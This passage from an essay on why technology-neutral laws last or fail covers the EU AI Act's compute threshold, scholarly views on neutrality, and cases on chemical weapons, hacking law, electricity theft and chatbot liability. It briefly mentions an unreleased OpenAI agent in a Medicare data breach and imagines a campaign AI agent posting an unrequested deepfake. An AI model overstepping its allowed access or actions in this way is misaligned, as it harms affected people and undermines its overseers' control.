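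After this repair, the rules are no longer technology-neutral in form, because they name a kind of AI and fix a number. That number can become outdated, as the 180 days in the American email law did. DeepSeek's cheaply trained system of January 2025 was built on its V3 model, which by outside estimates took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, under a third of the threshold. But Europeans do not have to wait for a legislature or a constitutional ruling to correct the number, as American email users did.

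Whether the original approach failed is debatable. Its defenders can point out that the list of uses is still the core of the Act, and that the same model can be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a police station. The negotiators were also lucky to find the problem while they were still drafting, so the gap affected nobody and did less harm than the others in this group. A faster process might have enacted the 2021 text, which left the models out.

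The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine providers of these models from August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late, but it did not propose postponing the duties on general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

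The new layer's definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach was an unreleased internal version doing a research task, so an equivalent incident at a European agency might fall outside these rules. But one of the Act's recitals says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Lawyers could argue for either reading, and a recital persuaded the Court in the gene-editing case.

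## Why some neutral laws last and others do not

The laws on embryos, old email and gene editing failed despite their neutral wording, yet other laws with equally broad wording have worked for inventions their drafters did not foresee. Legal scholars have argued for two decades about why, partly because they disagree about what "neutral" means.

### Several meanings of neutrality

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, the Dutch legal scholar Koops (2006) distinguished several meanings of technology neutrality, a slogan that governments were repeating about information and communications technology. The Canadian copyright scholar Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, sorts these meanings into three groups. The first concerns a rule's purpose, which should be to govern what people do and the effects, so that the same standard holds online and offline. The second concerns a rule's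 consequences, which should neither favour one technology over another nor slow development. The third, which drafters of statutes usually mean, is the technique of choosing wording that lasts without constant amendment.

These aims can conflict. To protect people equally online and offline, a legislature may need a special internet rule that is neutral in purpose but not in wording. Koops also saw a trade-off between wording abstract enough to last and wording concrete enough for people to know what the law requires. He suggested combining the two, with general rules in the statute, concrete rules at a lower level, and regular evaluation.

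The British scholar Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, doubted whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. He thought they treated it as unquestionably good, with almost no clear idea of what it meant.

A 2006 Canadian case that Craig describes supports him. A newspaper had put its back issues into a database, and its freelance writers claimed copyright in their articles. All nine Supreme Court judges accepted that copyright law should be neutral between media. Five held that the database reproduced the separate articles, which favoured the freelancers. The other four considered it the electronic equivalent of old newspapers stacked on a shelf. The Act's wording, a right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever", had lasted almost unchanged since 1921, but neither it nor the principle of neutrality determined which comparison the judges should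 make.

### The case for naming the technology

The American scholar Paul Ohm argues that surveillance law should often name specific technologies. His opponents say that neutral law treats similar things alike, keeps up with change, and spares legislators from having to understand engineering. Their favourite example of a technology-specific law that became outdated is the 1978 American law on foreign intelligence, which placed few restrictions on intercepting a foreigner's calls by satellite but many on intercepting them by cable. International calls later moved from satellites to fibre-optic cable, so spies needed court orders for calls that Congress had meant to let them intercept without one. Officials were pressing for a change by 2006, and Congress had removed the distinction for foreign targets by 2008.

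Ohm worries that a technology-neutral rule will also apply to every future means of communication, regardless of the effect on privacy. A law that names a technology goes out of date, and the government then has to return to Congress and justify new powers. He sees this as an advantage because it works much like an expiry date.

Broad wording can keep a law applicable to new technology but leave people with less protection, as happened with phone tracking. Investigators can use a pen register, a device that records the numbers a phone dials, with a court order that is much easier to get than a warrant. In 2001 Congress widened the definition of a pen register to include "signaling information". Izant (2016) points out that Congress had earlier failed to foresee IMSI-catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast and can locate the phones around them. The Justice Department treated the wider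 definition as covering these devices, and its policy did not generally require a warrant for them until 2015.

But an outdated law forces a legislature to act only if it hurts somebody powerful. The intelligence agencies got their amendment in about two years. Ordinary email users are still waiting for Congress to remove the 180-day rule from its statute, which Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* calls "sorely in need of an update". People harmed by chatbots would probably be in the same position as email users, so Ohm's argument suits limits on government power better than consumer protection.

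Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, makes a broader criticism, using American copyright law. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises his four problems as prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense:

- Legislators cannot foresee an invention, and they also cannot foresee what it will cost to apply the old rules to it.
- Broad wording has a wide uncertain edge, and companies litigate over it for years because everyone assumes that a neutral law needs no updating.
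- Judges compare technologies differently. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability because the designs differed.
- Old rules fit established businesses, so applying them to newcomers is not neutral between competitors.

Under Greenberg's alternative, which he calls "technological discrimination", a statute would list categories of known technology, such as devices that record films, and would be neutral only within each category. Courts and an agency would decide whether an invention belonged to a listed category. If it did not, its maker would usually pay copyright owners a fee and continue offering it. Aereo sought a similar arrangement when it asked for a cable company's licence.

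Linford accepts most of Greenberg's account of the problem but not the proposed solution. He argues that each category would have its own uncertain boundary, so the statute would have many instead of one, and officials would do the guessing that judges do now. He would rather have courts award a fee where they now choose between shutting a service down and letting it operate without paying. The EU's AI Act is now a mixture of the kind Greenberg proposes, and it will test the idea better than copyright has.

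### Four ways to become obsolete

Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, collected 62 works, published between 1930 and 2024, that called laws obsolete. He concluded that a rule becomes obsolete when changed circumstances undermine its assumptions and make it less likely to do more good than harm, and he found four ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would different wording have helped? |
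|---|---|---|
| People stop obeying the rule, or officials cannot enforce it | Copyright, once the internet made copying cheap | Hardly |
| The rule no longer achieves its aim | An American wiretap law that protected messages in transit, but not emails stored on a computer | Yes, if it had covered storage |
| The aim disappears | California's 1872 presumption that a husband living with his wife is the father of her child, after paternity tests | Not worth trying |
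| The rule starts to do harm | Landowners' ownership of the air above their land, after the aeroplane | Perhaps, with a limit on height |

The first two rows correspond roughly to enforcement gaps and coverage gaps. A gap analysis can easily miss the last row, because reviewers look for harms that no rule covers, and in that row a rule applies as written. Salvador also warns that calling a rule obsolete is partly a value judgement, since people disagree about what the rule was for.

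### The case for leaving general law alone

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly avoid legislating in response to new technology. General rules of negligence, contract and fraud concern how people treat each other, so the tool rarely matters. Robbery is the same wrong whether the robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, not on whether a human wrote it. An American court once held a phone company liable for a misprinted slogan in its directory, and Dickinson argues that a company whose chatbot invents a criminal record can be liable on the same principle.

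Dickinson argues that new statutes age worse for several reasons. Legislators would need knowledge that is scattered among millions of people, and much of it does not exist until those people have to make a choice. Large companies supply the expertise and shape the rules, as he says they did with California's privacy law. Officials enforce selectively, and procedural requirements slow updates to the rules. These problems are worst for detailed rules, whereas a standard such as reasonable care leaves the details to a judge who knows the facts. He would therefore let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm.

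Dickinson's history includes good examples of bad statutes, such as a former Minnesota law that required licensed lift operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. A footnote gives a counterexample, an 1895 case in which a Wisconsin court dismissed an injured person's claim against a lift manufacturer because the two had no contract. General law did cover lifts, as he says, but in this case it left the victim with no claim against the manufacturer. American courts began to abandon the contract requirement only in 1916.

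The airspace rule is also awkward for his argument, because judges made it. The Supreme Court discarded the rule in 1946, but relied on an earlier statute in which Congress had declared the air a public highway.

Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking law of 1986. Congress extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. It punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and by the 2000s that phrase arguably made it a crime for an employee to check personal email at work. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase more narrowly in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

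The Act aged badly because its troublesome words were broad and their reach grew as computers spread, not because it was too specific. That is closer to Greenberg's complaint about neutral law. The courts took 35 years to settle the question. Dickinson also counts the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which Congress enacted, among the general laws that already work. His evidence therefore supports broad rules over narrow ones more than it supports judges over legislatures.

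Dickinson concedes that negligence is harder to apply when nobody can trace an accident to a human mistake. The law could leave the loss with the victim, who can insure against it, or make the company liable without fault. It could presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it, which helped the plaintiffs who sued Toyota over cars that accelerated by themselves. Or it could compare the AI's record with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause when doing the same task. He says many of these could work. But they give victims very different chances of compensation, so somebody has to choose, and a court can choose only when a suitable case reaches it.

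Another limit, which matters more for AI agents, is that courts act after a harm, when somebody who knows about it brings a case. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI told it, and negligence law would not have required the company to send a warning within a fixed time. Only a legislature, or a regulator it has empowered, can impose a general duty to test or report.

### Laws that held

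**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. It defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things, regardless of how it is made. It separately lists the chemicals for governments and inspectors to monitor.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. No Novichok was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but the convention's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons covered it. Member states added Novichoks to the lists in November 2019. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with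 a related agent that was still unlisted, and the general ban covered that agent too.

The treaty's enforcement was weaker than its coverage, because inspectors organise their routine work around the lists. Its exemption for law enforcement was also unclear. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exemption allowed this, and did not rule out such aerosols until 2021.

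Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not define "computer", and it has since covered phones, cloud servers and internet-connected doorbells without any argument about whether they count. In 1997 a court held that two police officers who had looked up cars for private reasons had not broken the Act, because they were authorised to access the data. The US Supreme Court reached much the same result under American law in 2021.

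The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not define "computer", and that word has lasted better than the Act's idea of authorisation, which depends on how people behave online. In 2005 a judge dismissed a case against a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, reasoning that a mail server exists to receive email, which suggested that the sender had permission. The High Court disagreed in 2006, and Parliament created a wider offence the same year. Security researchers still complain that the Act has no public-interest defence.

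**Theft of electricity.** How long a law lasts can also depend on how judges interpret it. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a dentist who had tampered with his meter had stolen "goods". According to Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, the court reasoned that theft law protects people's assets, and that electricity can be stolen because it has value, people can control and transfer it, and it takes labour to produce. German judges had refused to extend theft law to electricity in the 1890s, so their parliament had to pass a special statute in 1900. In 2012 the Dutch court applied similar reasoning to a virtual mask and amulet that two boys had forced another boy to hand over in an online game.

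**Chatbots.** In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that a company is responsible for everything on its website, so the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake.

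Later rulings have been mixed. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him by inventing an accusation of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI for negligence and product liability over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company had been careless. Dickinson is right that old law applies to chatbots, but Moffatt had a screenshot, an easily calculated loss and a contract with the company, and many victims of AI will have none of these.

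### Five conditions for failure

Kaminski (2023) argues in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* that technology can unsettle law by changing the setting policymakers have in mind, which earlier scholars called the "imagined regulatory scene". Five features of that scene recur in the laws that failed, and a reviewer can turn each into a question.

| Condition | Laws that failed this way | Question for a reviewer |
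|---|---|---|
| A definition describes a process | UK embryo law | Could somebody reach the same result by another route? |
| The rule assumes a human actor | Australia's offence of unauthorised access | What if software does this and nobody intended it? |
| The rule takes a cost or scale for granted | US email law | What if this became free, or a million times as common? |
| An exemption rests on old practice | EU gene-technology law | Does the reason for the exemption hold for the new technique? |
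| A duty falls on somebody who no longer controls the risk | The EU's draft AI Act | Who could actually prevent the harm now? |

The laws that lasted give these conditions some support. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemicals by their effects rather than by how they are made, and its weak point was an exemption. In the Air Canada case, the airline controlled the website that misled its customer, and the tribunal did not need to identify a person who had made the false statement.

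The five conditions are far from a perfect guide to which neutral laws last. The Computer Misuse Act assumes a human actor, which caused little trouble for more than thirty years, until software began to choose its own actions. A reviewer can therefore use a condition to identify which invention would make a law fail, but not to predict when someone will build it. Some failures also fit none of the five conditions. Britain's forgery law, for example, failed because it assumed that a forger makes something lasting.

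A more serious problem is that the evidence is biased toward failures. These cases are famous because they went to the highest courts or embarrassed a government, and the five conditions come from failures whose causes were already known. Thousands of ordinary statutes have survived without anyone writing an article about them. Salvador's 62 works have the same bias, since he collected laws that somebody had already called obsolete.

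The bias could make a condition look predictive when it is not. Suppose a parliament passed 100 statutes in 1990 and ten of them later failed. If eight of the ten assumed a human actor, that assumption looks dangerous. But if 60 of the 90 survivors assumed one too, only 8 of the 68 statutes with that assumption failed, or 12 per cent, against 10 per cent overall. A proper test would take a random sample of old statutes, have lawyers who did not know the outcomes mark which conditions each one met, and count the failures. Until somebody does this, the conditions are useful for generating questions but not for predicting which laws will fail.

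### Putting the questions to a recent law

Singapore's 2024 ban on fake videos of election candidates is a good law to try them on, because it is recent and carefully drafted.

The question about process causes little difficulty, because the ban covers realistic content that somebody has digitally generated or altered and would still apply if video generators improved. It deliberately excludes an actor made up to look like the candidate.

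The law is harder to apply when no person decided to make or post the fake. If a campaign tells an AI agent to win votes, and the agent makes and posts a fake that nobody asked for, a court would have to decide who published it and whether that person had to know about it to be liable. The returning officer could still order a platform to take the fake down, so the uncertainty affects punishment more than removal.

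Officials can examine a dozen clips during a campaign of a few weeks, but probably not 50,000 slightly different versions.

The ban exempts private messages between individuals, which was sensible when such messages came from friends and relatives. A campaign's AI system could now send every voter a different video in a private chat. A court might find that the exemption does not cover these videos, because the software is not an individual and its messages are not private in the sense Parliament meant.

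A related difficulty is that companies cannot always control fakes or the models that can produce them. A platform can remove a public post, but it cannot find a fake inside an encrypted chat, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

At this point, a reviewer could wait to recommend an amendment. She could record that the exemption assumes people write their own private messages, and list the evidence that would justify reconsidering the exemption, such as the first election in any country in which a campaign sends voters individually made fakes.
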